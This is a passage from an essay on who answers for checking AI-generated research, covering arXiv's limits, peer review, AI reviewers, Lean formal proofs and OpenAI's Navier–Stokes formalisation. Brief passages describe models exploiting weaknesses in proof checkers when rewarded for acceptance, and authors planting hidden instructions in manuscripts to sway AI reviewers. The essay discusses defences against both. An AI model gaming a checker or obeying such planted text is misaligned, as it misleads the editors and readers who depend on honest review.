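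ArXiv still usually holds all co-authors responsible, but its exception for very large collaborations supports Levy's argument. If a collaboration of thousands posted an offending paper, arXiv would not suspend everyone on the list. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv would rely on the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted without permission, although arXiv might suspend that person too. He said there had been several cases in which a member skipped the collaboration's internal checks or an outsider added the collaboration's name to a paper without telling anyone.

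arXiv's latest rule, in effect since October 1, limits each person to submitting two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers a person could write, and moderators could restrict the few people who far exceeded it. AI has made that limit hard to identify. arXiv describes the new rule as a stopgap while it works out better practices and improves its tools.

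Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit of two, because moderators have to read them as well, but a joint paper counts only for the person who uploads it (The Insider). The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns uploading. A group of ten could still submit twenty papers a month, while a careful author who works alone and has three good papers ready in October has to hold one back until November.

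The first month's figures show no clear effect from the limit. ArXiv received 40,363 submissions in September and about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). It had received 26,646 in September 2025 (RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*), so submissions had been growing by about 3.5% a month. At that rate, arXiv would have received about 41,800 in October without the limit.

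One month is too short a test because some months are always busier than others. The total may also be the wrong thing to measure. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If the limit stops those authors, moderators could have less work even while the total grows. To find out, arXiv would have to publish how many hours its moderators work and how many papers they reject, before and after the change.

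### Journals and conferences

Journals' rules on disclosing AI use haven't worked well so far. Few authors report using it, and Ma cites a large study which suggests that the rules haven't restrained AI-assisted writing either. Authors who used a chatbot may not disclose it because they fear that reviewers will think less of the paper, and an editor who suspects them usually can't prove it.

Machine-learning conferences also have to regulate their reviewers. For its 2026 conference, ICLR let reviewers use AI models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for what they submitted, and it warned that it could reject the papers of people who broke the rules. That is a serious threat, since many reviewers are also authors. Yet Pangram Labs estimated that AI wrote about a fifth of the conference's reviews. Those may include reviews by people who read the paper and only asked a chatbot to write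 up their notes. But the estimate suggests that holding individual reviewers responsible, under threat of a penalty, doesn't ensure that they do the work.

Peer review may also change less than people expect. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and his colleagues used AI to compare about 73,000 biomedical preprints with the versions that journals published. According to 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), the main conclusions had changed substantially in only 10% of them, and half had only minor changes. When authors changed their conclusions, they more often made them more cautious.

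The finding could mean that most of the preprints were already sound, or that the reviewers missed faults. The study also compared only abstracts and left out preprints that no journal accepted. If reviewers help mostly by rejecting bad papers, this comparison would not show it.

### People whose job is to check

Researchers do most of the checking in science in addition to their own work. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises an essay proposing that research institutions may need new roles, such as AI-validation specialists. The essay warns that heavy reliance on AI agents could create a responsibility gap, and that automating routine tasks could leave future scientists with weaker skills.

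A validation specialist could do for AI-assisted research roughly what a statistician does for a clinical trial. She could rerun the code, compare a sample of citations with their sources, and test whether a model's results change when she rewords the prompt. At a university that publishes 3,000 papers a year, perhaps 300 would rely heavily on AI. The university would need about two specialists if each of those papers took ten hours to check, and seven or eight if each took forty, which would be a large but not absurd expense.

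However, such a specialist could not judge whether a new result in immunology is significant or repeats earlier work, unless she were an immunologist. She would also work for an institution that benefits from publishing more. A university could reduce this conflict of interest by having her report to someone other than the head of the department whose papers she checks, and by protecting her from dismissal when she finds faults. Without such protection, she might become a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, blamed for papers she had no power to stop.

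### Papers that several people can check in parts

People could share the work more easily if papers came in pieces they could check separately. Ma argues that ordinary papers make this hard because an author has a network of claims, evidence and assumptions in mind but writes it up as continuous text, leaving out many of the connections. Each reviewer then has to reconstruct the network before testing any part of it.

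Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper, as a diagram he calls a blueprint. Each claim, piece of evidence, assumption or definition is a separate item, and labelled arrows show which items support or contradict others. Each item also has a status. A claim starts as a draft, becomes "stated" once the author has formulated it precisely, and becomes "supported" when she considers the evidence sufficient. Evidence can be missing, cited or verified.

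The health researcher whose model adjusted its data for income but not for age shows how this might work. Her main claim could be that people who eat less of some nutrient are more often depressed. A programmer could rerun the analysis and a nutritionist could judge whether the survey measured diet well enough, and neither would have to check the other's part. A third reviewer could attach a "risk" to the claim, asking why the analysis did not adjust for age. The researcher would have to answer the objection, change the evidence, or move the claim back from "supported" to "stated". In an ordinary paper, she could mention the problem briefly near the end and leave the abstract unchanged.

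Ma took the idea from a tool that mathematicians use to plan formal proofs. Terence Tao and his collaborators used it when they formalised a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. They divided the proof into many small statements, so that people who did not understand the whole proof could work on a single one. Lean then checked whether each statement was correct. Other fields have no equivalent check, so a claim's status records only what its author believes. Ma's software warns when an author marks a claim as supported without linking it to any support, or when two claims support each other, but it cannot assess the quality of the evidence.

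Nobody has yet shown that blueprints save time, and Ma presents the idea as a hypothesis to test. If a blueprint takes an author twenty hours to make and saves each careful reader two, it takes ten careful readers to make up for the author's time. A result that many laboratories plan to use will have that many, unlike a paper that only two reviewers ever read closely. An AI agent could draft the blueprint much faster, but an author who accepts the draft without understanding it only gives others another document to check.

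Dividing up the checking also brings back the problem of the milligrams and micrograms, because each reviewer may correctly approve one part of an argument that fails as a whole. Ma allows for a special item that explains how several pieces of evidence work together, and someone has to read those items with the whole argument in mind.

### When everyone is responsible

When a whole community shares the duty to check a claim, the claim can easily go unchecked. If a proof has a hundred qualified readers, each with an independent 2% chance of checking it carefully, the chance that at least one of them does is 87%. If each reader's chance falls to 0.2% because they assume someone else is checking, the chance that anyone does falls to 18%. A larger community doesn't help if its size leads people to leave the work to others.

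Something like this may have happened with OpenAI's October release. It drew wide interest, but no one was responsible for keeping a public count of the results that experts had confirmed, and there still appears to be no such count.

Institutions can also leave the work of checking to one another. ArXiv now wants journals or conferences to review survey articles before it accepts them. The journals and conferences send these articles to unpaid reviewers, some of whom seem to pass them on to a chatbot. Each step makes sense for whoever takes it, but arXiv has partly reduced its own workload by adding to that of journals, conferences and their reviewers.

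Defenders of the community view can fairly argue that scientists have always corrected important mistakes without anyone being assigned the job. The experts who objected to OpenAI's August papers, for example, were volunteers. But volunteers check what interests them. In a release as large as October's, they are likely to check the result on the Riemann zeta function and ignore less interesting manuscripts. Holding the community responsible for those manuscripts won't help someone who later relies on one that nobody checked.

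The community can prevent this only by assigning the shared duty to particular people. For each large release, or each section of a preprint server, one named person should be responsible for getting the claims checked, though she need not check them herself. Levy rightly found this too weak a condition for authorship, but it describes a coordinator's job well. The Hastings Center essay adds that some decisions, such as approving a paper for publication, may call for strict limits on automation. With such limits, a person would make the decision and could explain it.

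The coordinator also needs a budget, or she can only ask colleagues for favours. The editorial *AI in scientific publishing* (2026) argues that rigorous human checking of AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive. Administrative work takes time too. Boboris reports that September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests at arXiv. If each took ten minutes, they would keep about nine people busy full-time for the month. With a budget, the coordinator would also have to be honest about what she can promise. If it pays for 400 hours and each claim takes 40, she can have ten claims checked and should say publicly that she has no one to check the rest.

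Records are just as important. When a journal publishes a paper, readers learn that it passed peer review, but usually not whether anyone reran the code or looked up the references. A public record could list each part of the evaluation separately. For the study of diet and depression, it might look like this:

| Question | Who checked it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited sources support the claims? | A librarian, using a sample of 20 | Two did not, and the author corrected them |
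| Does the code reproduce the results? | A validation specialist | Yes |
| Is the adjustment for income justified? | A statistician | Unresolved |
| Is the finding new? | Nobody yet | Unknown |

The last row is the most useful because the next willing expert can see from it where to start. Such a record would also keep several people from repeating the same check while another part goes unread. A junior scientist may not want her name next to a criticism of a powerful colleague, so an editor could keep the names private and publish the rest. A reviewer can claim to have checked something she hasn't, so somebody should repeat a small random sample of the checks. Repeating one in twenty would add about 5% to the work of checking.

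Claims that nobody has checked need a clear label. The Yang–Mills committee eventually marked its documents as unassessed, and RMF24 describes Hexagon, a website that collects AI-generated "pre-preprints", which mathematicians and other scientists still have to verify and understand. Keeping such work on a separate site lets people share it without making it look like an ordinary paper. But readers can easily miss a label on the website when someone cites the manuscript elsewhere, so the label should also appear in the manuscript and in any paper that relies on it.

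How prominent the label needs to be depends on who might act on the claim. According to 72news.ru, arXiv founder Paul Ginsparg has said that a crazy theory of cosmology would do no lasting damage if it got out. A false claim about a drug could do a lot of damage. Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor (2026), in *Responsible AI for Research*, point out that people often base political, professional and personal decisions on research, and that most of them cannot judge it for themselves. The label should therefore stay until someone records that they have checked the claim, however much time has passed.

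## The view that machines should do the checking

Even a coordinator with a budget and good records can only get papers checked as fast as people can read them. Suppose a field receives ten manuscripts a month and can check them all. If AI output doubles every year while the number of qualified readers grows by 5% a year, in five years the field will receive 320 manuscripts a month and be able to check only about thirteen. Better pay and organisation might double or triple that capacity, but most manuscripts would still go unchecked. Automated checking can keep up because, like automated production, it grows with the supply of computing power.

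The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence used both people and AI to review papers for its 2026 meeting. It received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to handle them, nearly three times as many. No conference can keep adding people at that rate. AAAI also had an AI system review every paper that reached the full review stage. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. If a person needs five hours to review a paper, reviewing that many would take about sixty years of full-time work.

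The case is even stronger in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines of Lean code, according to *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). Nobody has to read them all to believe the theorem, which is a single sentence about whole numbers. An unknown student's proof has to pass the same check as OpenAI's, and a reader who distrusts OpenAI can run the check herself. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the public repository for its Lean code on fluid equations, points to instructions for doing this with a separate tool.

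Mathematicians rarely used formal proofs in the past because writing them was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). AI systems can now write them in hours or days, so it has become realistic to ask for a formal proof with every AI-generated theorem.

### How Lean checks a proof

Consider the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. To check it in Lean, someone has to write three things:

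1. **A definition.** A whole number is even if it equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*.
2. **A statement.** If *a* and *b* are even, then *a* + *b* is even.
3. **A proof.** Since *a* = 2*j* and *b* = 2*k*, their sum is 2*j* + 2*k* = 2(*j* + *k*), which has the form that the definition requires.

In research mathematics, most definitions come from Mathlib, a large shared library. Authors usually write proofs with tactics, commands that fill in routine steps. Each tactic produces a complete record of those steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that record against the rules of Lean's logic. A faulty tactic may fail to produce a proof, but a sound kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces. People therefore have to trust the kernel but not the much larger body of software around it.

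Proofs can also have gaps. An author who hasn't yet proved a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will provisionally treat the step as true. The editor shows a warning if the gap is in the theorem itself, but not if it is in an earlier result the theorem depends on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem relies on, meaning everything it assumes without proof. A normal proof uses no axioms beyond three standard ones. Anything else on the list is a gap or an extra assumption that a reader should look into.

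The guide distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which try to trick the reader or exploit a bug, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible precaution even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone, because rewarding a model for getting code accepted may teach it to exploit weaknesses in the checker.

The strictest test in the guide uses a tool called Comparator. A person first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. The tool then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, runs it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the statement in the file. According to the Lean Language Reference, one still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator itself, the isolated environment, and the person who wrote the statement.

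Software developers can do a lot about most items on that list. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker, which can verify all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original. The two checkers are unlikely to have exactly the same bug. Rute (2025) argued on a Lean users' forum that if a tool for comparing proofs with statements ever approved a wrong proof, its developers should treat this like a bug in the kernel. Few scientific instruments get this much scrutiny. But a second checker cannot find a mistake in the statement, because it checks the proof against the same statement.

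### A flawless proof of the wrong statement

Suppose someone defines an even number as one that equals 2 × *k*, but lets *k* be a fraction. Then 3 is even, because it equals 2 × 1.5, and Lean will accept a proof that every whole number is even. The proof has no mistakes, but its definition doesn't match the usual meaning of "even".

Most people would notice that error. A misplaced "if" is harder to spot. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Compare two ways of writing it:

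- For every even *n* > 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that *p* and *q* are prime **and** *p* + *q* = *n*.
- For every even *n* > 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that **if** *p* and *q* are prime, then *p* + *q* = *n*.

The version with "and" is Goldbach's conjecture. The version with "if" can be proved in one line by letting *p* and *q* both be 4. Since 4 is not prime, the condition after "if" is false, and in logic an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would accept this proof for every *n*. In a long file, a tired reader could easily mistake the second version for the first.

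Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. In an example based on one from Bastounis and colleagues, an author defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such number, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 always works. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code continues with *n* = 0 and proves facts about a number that doesn't exist.

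Checking statement fidelity for the Navier–Stokes problem takes more expertise. The official problem can be settled by proving any one of four statements, labelled A to D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Someone has to compare the Lean version with the official one, including the conditions on that force. A reader told only that the equations "break down" might think OpenAI had proved this for a fluid with no outside force, which C and D do not establish.

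### The mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Even when the formal statement is correct, the formal proof may not follow the written one. An AI system typically translates a proof by revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it uses the paper's argument.

Bastounis and colleagues, the Cambridge-led team behind the October study, showed this with a small example. They gave ChatGPT a written proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). ChatGPT used the correct factorisation and produced a valid Lean proof. Anyone who saw the written proof next to the successful Lean check might have thought that Lean had verified the written proof.

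The team then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the accompanying Lean code. One mismatch is at Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation with a known function *F* and an unknown function, written *N*⁻¹*F*. The lemma limits how large the solution and its derivatives can be. A function's first derivative measures how fast it changes, its second how fast that rate changes, and so on. The two versions are

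Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

The subscript on each pair of bars is the number of derivatives included in the function's size, and *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants that do not depend on *F*. When *m* = 0, the bound is on the solution itself, and it depends on four derivatives of *F* in the paper and five in the Lean code. If the first four are small but the fifth is enormous, the paper's bound is useful but the Lean bound is nearly useless.

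The difference comes from the proofs, which both break *F* into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions. Solving the equation can magnify each wave by a factor of up to roughly its frequency. In the paper, four extra derivatives are enough to offset this and make the contributions shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, so their sum is finite. The Lean proof uses one derivative to offset the magnification and then applies a general result that needs four more.

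Another mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, where the proof compares two possible solutions. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between their velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and the code proves it differently. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

Despite these mismatches, the theorem holds if its formal statement is right, because the Lean proof uses its own versions of the bounds and is complete. The Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem. He and his colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Scientific American reported in September that the Lean check "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness, which was reasonable for the theorem but not for the paper's argument. A mathematician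 who wants to use Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives in her own work has to check it herself.

OpenAI's response that its models may have produced two distinct proofs is plausible, since its September announcement says that the internal model's agents found the proof and that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the Lean version. The repository describes the code as formalising the paper's results, which is accurate even if the arguments differ. But OpenAI did not disclose the difference, and others had to discover it. Buzzard told a Royal Society meeting in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

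Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate all of mathematics faithfully. They construct definitions for which no program can always determine whether the thing being defined exists, and so whether there is anything to translate. But a human would get stuck on the same definitions, and few papers contain anything like them. The argument does not establish how often a good system makes mistakes with ordinary papers.

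### AI reviewers in fields without formal proof

Other fields have nothing like Lean's kernel. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright argues for automated checks wherever possible but points out that no single method can verify every scientific claim. Checking a claim may require laboratory work in biology or clinical trials in medicine. An AI reviewer instead reads the paper, as a human referee does, and writes criticisms. These may be wrong, so how far to rely on the reviewer depends on how often it is right.

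In the most detailed comparison so far, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms on whether each was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a measure combining all three, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%.

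The result is striking, but the comparison favoured the AI reviewers in one respect. Their instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, and they averaged about four, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. A reviewer who lists only her best points will usually have a higher success rate than one who also mentions typos. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. They often misunderstood the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material in long supplementary files, or treated minor issues as serious. And because every paper in the sample was eventually published, the study can't show how well AI reviewers recognise papers that should not be published.

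The AAAI trial was much larger but relied on opinions. Each paper received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI system examined the paper in stages, ran code to test calculations, searched the web for related work and criticised its own draft. Authors and programme committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, rating reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine questions, and their biggest advantage, 0.67 points, was in identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought that AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to make too much of minor issues. Participation was voluntary. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, but may not have known whether a criticism was right.

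Other studies test whether AI reviewers reach the same verdicts as people. *ReviewerToo* (2025) used an AI model to classify 1,963 submissions to the ICLR conference as accept or reject. The model matched the conference's decision 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. This comparison favors the human reviewers, because their recommendations helped determine the decisions. Matching decisions is also a weak test, because a model could correctly reject a paper for a mistaken reason.

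*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared how an AI judge and human experts chose the better of two AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. The experts' agreement was not much above the 50% expected by chance, and the test used only ten pairs of reports, so these results are too weak to conclude that the AI judge was better than the experts.

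AI reviewers seem to be weakest at judging originality and significance. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o review papers from two 2024 finance conferences, then checked which ones later appeared in the top three finance journals. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published, after allowing for the authors' reputations; for example, a rate of 20 in 100 would rise to about 29. The model's scores for correctness and exposition helped predict publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in accounting papers and with the newer GPT-5.

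The finance study used publication as its measure of quality, so the model may have recognised some original papers that journals missed. But *ReviewerToo* also found that its AI reviewers struggled to judge how new a method was, though they were good at checking facts and covering the literature. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) found that models could often separate articles that experts had recommended from others, but could not reliably tell good articles from very good ones. A journal could therefore use a model to look for errors or make a first selection, but would still need people to judge which results matter.

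All these studies tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, so current systems may do better. Another difficulty is that a paper's published reviews may have been in a model's training data. Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), in *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, designed a comparison to avoid this. They work with The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their reports. They plan to have GPT-5 Pro rate 59 papers that already have human evaluations, using the same criteria, and then move to papers whose human evaluations are not yet public and so cannot be in the training data. The October 2025 version gives no results.

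### When the author and the checker make the same mistakes

A second check helps only if it catches errors the first one missed. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, about 10 of every 1,000 errors will get past both. If they miss the same errors, 100 will, as many as with one checker. A model that writes a paper and a model that reviews it may have been trained on much of the same text, so they could easily share misconceptions.

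Kim and colleagues found signs of this problem. Between pairs of AI reviewers, 21% of criticisms overlapped, compared with 3% between pairs of humans. The three AI reviewers came from different companies, so adding a reviewer from another company might not help much. The study did not measure which problems all the reviewers missed, but reviewers that notice the same things probably also overlook many of the same things.

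The same risk arises when an AI system checks a Lean translation. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean and had used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users quickly disputed the announcement, as Bastounis and colleagues recount. One of them examined a book in which Meta had claimed to formalise 56% of the target statements and reported that he could not find one without a fatal error. The code had passed both Lean's check and the AI reviewers' check, and only people who knew the subject noticed the errors.

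OpenAI's attempt at First Proof, a set of ten research problems from early 2026, is a less clear case. The company had its model and ChatGPT go back and forth to verify the proofs. OpenAI at first believed its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but the organisers' commentary and other outside analysis led it to conclude otherwise. People at the company had also chosen among the attempts, so the automated checking wasn't solely at fault.

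AI reviewers may also prefer AI-written papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found this preference with several different models as reviewers. Human judges then compared fifteen pairs of papers with some of the largest score gaps in favor of the AI-written paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%, though pairs with such large gaps exaggerate the usual disagreement between human and AI reviewers. Even so, a journal that relied on such reviewers would reward authors for letting a model write the paper.

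Authors could also manipulate an AI reviewer. They might hide text in a manuscript that a model would read but a human would not see, such as instructions to give a favourable review. They could also run the reviewer privately and keep changing the paper until it passed. If a flawed paper has a 20% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Repeated attempts don't cause this problem with Lean, because a proof that passes on the tenth attempt is as valid as one that passes on the first.

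Journals can make an AI reviewer harder to fool by removing hidden text from submissions, keeping the reviewer's exact version private and limiting resubmissions. They can also reduce what an author gains by fooling it. AAAI's system gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers, so a favorable AI review could not by itself get a paper accepted.

### Using machines to help human judges

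AI criticism may be more useful as advice to a human judge than as a verdict. Among the AAAI committee members who answered the survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. These answers suggest that people and machines are good at finding different problems, which is the main thing that makes a second check worthwhile. In the *Nature* study, too, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues no human reviewer had mentioned.

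However, only 13.8% of the committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The others may have already reached the right conclusion, or they may have dismissed good criticism. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a similar reaction at ICLR in 2025, where an AI tool commented on reviewers' reports. In surveys and interviews, reviewers welcomed help making their reports clearer but resisted comments that challenged their authority to judge the paper.

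The Cambridge team used AI more successfully. They asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies between Lemma 8.6 and its Lean version, and in less than four minutes it pointed to the relevant page of the paper and lines of code. They found the manual checking delicate and very time-consuming, but they knew where to start. A specific criticism is useful even from an unreliable source, because an expert can test it. If ChatGPT had replied that the translation was faithful, they would have had to compare everything themselves or trust the answer.

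Researchers could test directly whether AI criticism makes human decisions more accurate. They could plant errors in a set of papers, give half the reviewers an AI critique, and count how many errors each group found and how many sound papers it rejected. In the AAAI survey, reviewers reported whether the AI review had influenced them, but their answers couldn't show whether that influence had improved their decisions.

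### Who answers for the checker

People who use a machine because they cannot check a claim themselves need some reason to trust the machine. If they test it with another machine, they need a reason to trust that one too. At some point a person has to choose a machine, test it on cases where the answer is known, and take responsibility for what it misses.

For Lean, this work is manageable. Programmers can inspect the small kernel and compare it with independent checkers, while mathematicians concentrate on the formal statements. If 156 groups in OpenAI's October release have formal proofs and an expert needs an hour to check each statement, checking them all would take her 156 hours. If she checked a sample of thirty and found no mistakes, as many as one in ten of all the statements might still be wrong, so at an hour each it makes more sense to check every one. Some statements will take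 much longer. The Yang–Mills committee spent days on the definitions for a single theorem.

AI reviewers need far more testing. AAAI's organisers planted errors in published papers to see how many their system would catch, though planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. They also inspected the output for the first 30% of submissions before processing the rest. Kim and colleagues turned their experts' ratings into a benchmark for testing new models without repeating all 469 hours of work. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the three newer models they report, scoring 50.5% on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Such tests have to be repeated when a company updates its model or when authors learn how to get past it.

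Once someone has tested a checker, sampling can save much of the remaining work. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 200 of which have a serious error. Its AI checker flags 160 of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 80 sound ones. The other 760 pass, including 40 with serious errors. For simplicity, assume an expert needs ten hours to check a paper and never misses an error.

| What the experts check | Hours of expert work | Flawed papers they don't catch |
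|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 papers | 10,000 | 0 |
| Only the 240 flagged papers | 2,400 | 40 |
| The flagged papers and a random 100 of the others | 3,400 | About 35 |

The random sample catches only about five more flawed papers, but the journal needs it to estimate how many the checker misses. If the experts find five flawed papers in the sample, the journal can estimate that about 5% of the passed papers are flawed, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, or between about a dozen and 85 papers. To be reasonably confident that the figure was below 1%, the experts would have to check about 300 passed papers, which would take another 3,000 hours, and find no errors.

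The journal's editor cannot know which 35 papers are wrong, so it would be unfair to blame her for missing any particular one. But she chose the checker and decided how many papers to sample, and she can be responsible for those decisions. She should publish the estimated error rate, correct papers when someone finds a mistake, and stop using the checker if it misses too many errors. Even if she buys the checker from a company, she has to test it on her journal's papers.

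Hardwig's chain of trust then ends with an editor who has evidence about the checker but not about each paper. That may be enough for a reader deciding which papers to look at first. But a doctor about to change a patient's treatment because of one of the 760 papers needs someone to have checked that paper.

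## Whether judging a result requires understanding it

Machines can do much of the judging if a result only has to be correct, but they cannot understand it on anyone's behalf. People who hold the four views of responsibility disagree about whether someone must understand it. Those who hold authors responsible want someone who can defend each claim, while those who favour machine checking will accept a result from a checker that someone has tested. The advisory group falls between these two, asking for understanding but letting a company publish first. Those who rely on the scientific community need someone in it to understand the result, but it can be anyone.

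Mathematicians had a similar argument about computers decades before AI systems wrote proofs.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and considered one with the fewest countries. They argued that this map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring countries. For each arrangement, they then used a computer to show that one could shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours, and turn that colouring into one for the original. The map would therefore not need a fifth colour, so no such map exists.

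In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that accepting the four-color theorem changed what counts as a proof. Until then, he thought, a proof had to be convincing to mathematicians, readable in full by a person, and expressible in a formal language. Nobody had read through the computer's part of this proof, so mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on evidence that the machine worked properly, much as a chemist relies on evidence about her instruments.

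Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs, but later he leaves out the long ones and assures his colleagues that he has checked them. Eventually they accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, though people have better reasons to trust the computer. When AI companies publish their proofs, they are in a better position than Simon, because anyone with enough time can read the proofs.

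Paul Teller (1980), in *Computer Proof*, replied that reading a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. In his view, Appel and Haken had changed how a proof is checked, not what a proof is. Teller seems to be right, especially since reading had already failed as a check on this problem. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the theorem that other mathematicians could follow, and Percy Heawood pointed out that it was wrong only eleven years later. Appel and Haken's theorem has held up better, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed a formal proof that removed most of the remaining doubt about whether it is true without making it much easier to see why.

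### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, after working on it with his student Samuel Ferguson. They reduced the problem to about 5,000 arrangements of spheres and used a computer to show that none is denser than the pyramid, which required solving about 100,000 smaller optimisation problems.

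The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. After four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations. Hales looked for a way to have a computer check the proof because the referees could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. The journal published a version of the proof in 2005. Hales and about twenty collaborators finished the formal proof in 2014.

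The referees probably understood Hales's strategy as well as anyone outside his team, but they still could not certify the result. The formal proof settled whether the result is correct, but someone who saw only the computer's confirmation would not learn why the pyramid is best. So understanding an argument may not be enough to verify it, and a good formal proof can make understanding the argument unnecessary, as long as people understand the statement being proved. In 2014 the team still had to understand the proof to formalise it, but AI systems can now formalise a proof that no person has followed.

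### Understanding as the aim of mathematics

The Fields medallist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians have always wanted more than to know which theorems are true. He thought the controversy over the four-colour proof arose because people also wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He compared measuring progress by the number of theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes.

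Thurston had seen a subject suffer when theorems came too quickly. Early in his career he proved major results about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Nobody had disputed that his theorems were correct, but *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes his recollection that people began leaving the field within a couple of years, although many interesting questions remained. He thought this happened because only readers with a similar background could follow his papers, and because he had left others few theorems to get credit for. He later published proofs more slowly and put more work into explaining the ideas behind them. This account is one man's memory of one subject.

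*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, an open letter that Tao (2026) posted in September 2026, makes a similar argument about AI. Its first signatories were 25 Fields medallists. The letter calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight. When only people could solve famous problems, a solution was a sure sign that someone had found a new idea, which others would then spend years discussing and simplifying until it was fit for a textbook. A company can now announce a solution before anyone has understood the idea behind it, so the number of solved problems no longer shows how much people have learned.

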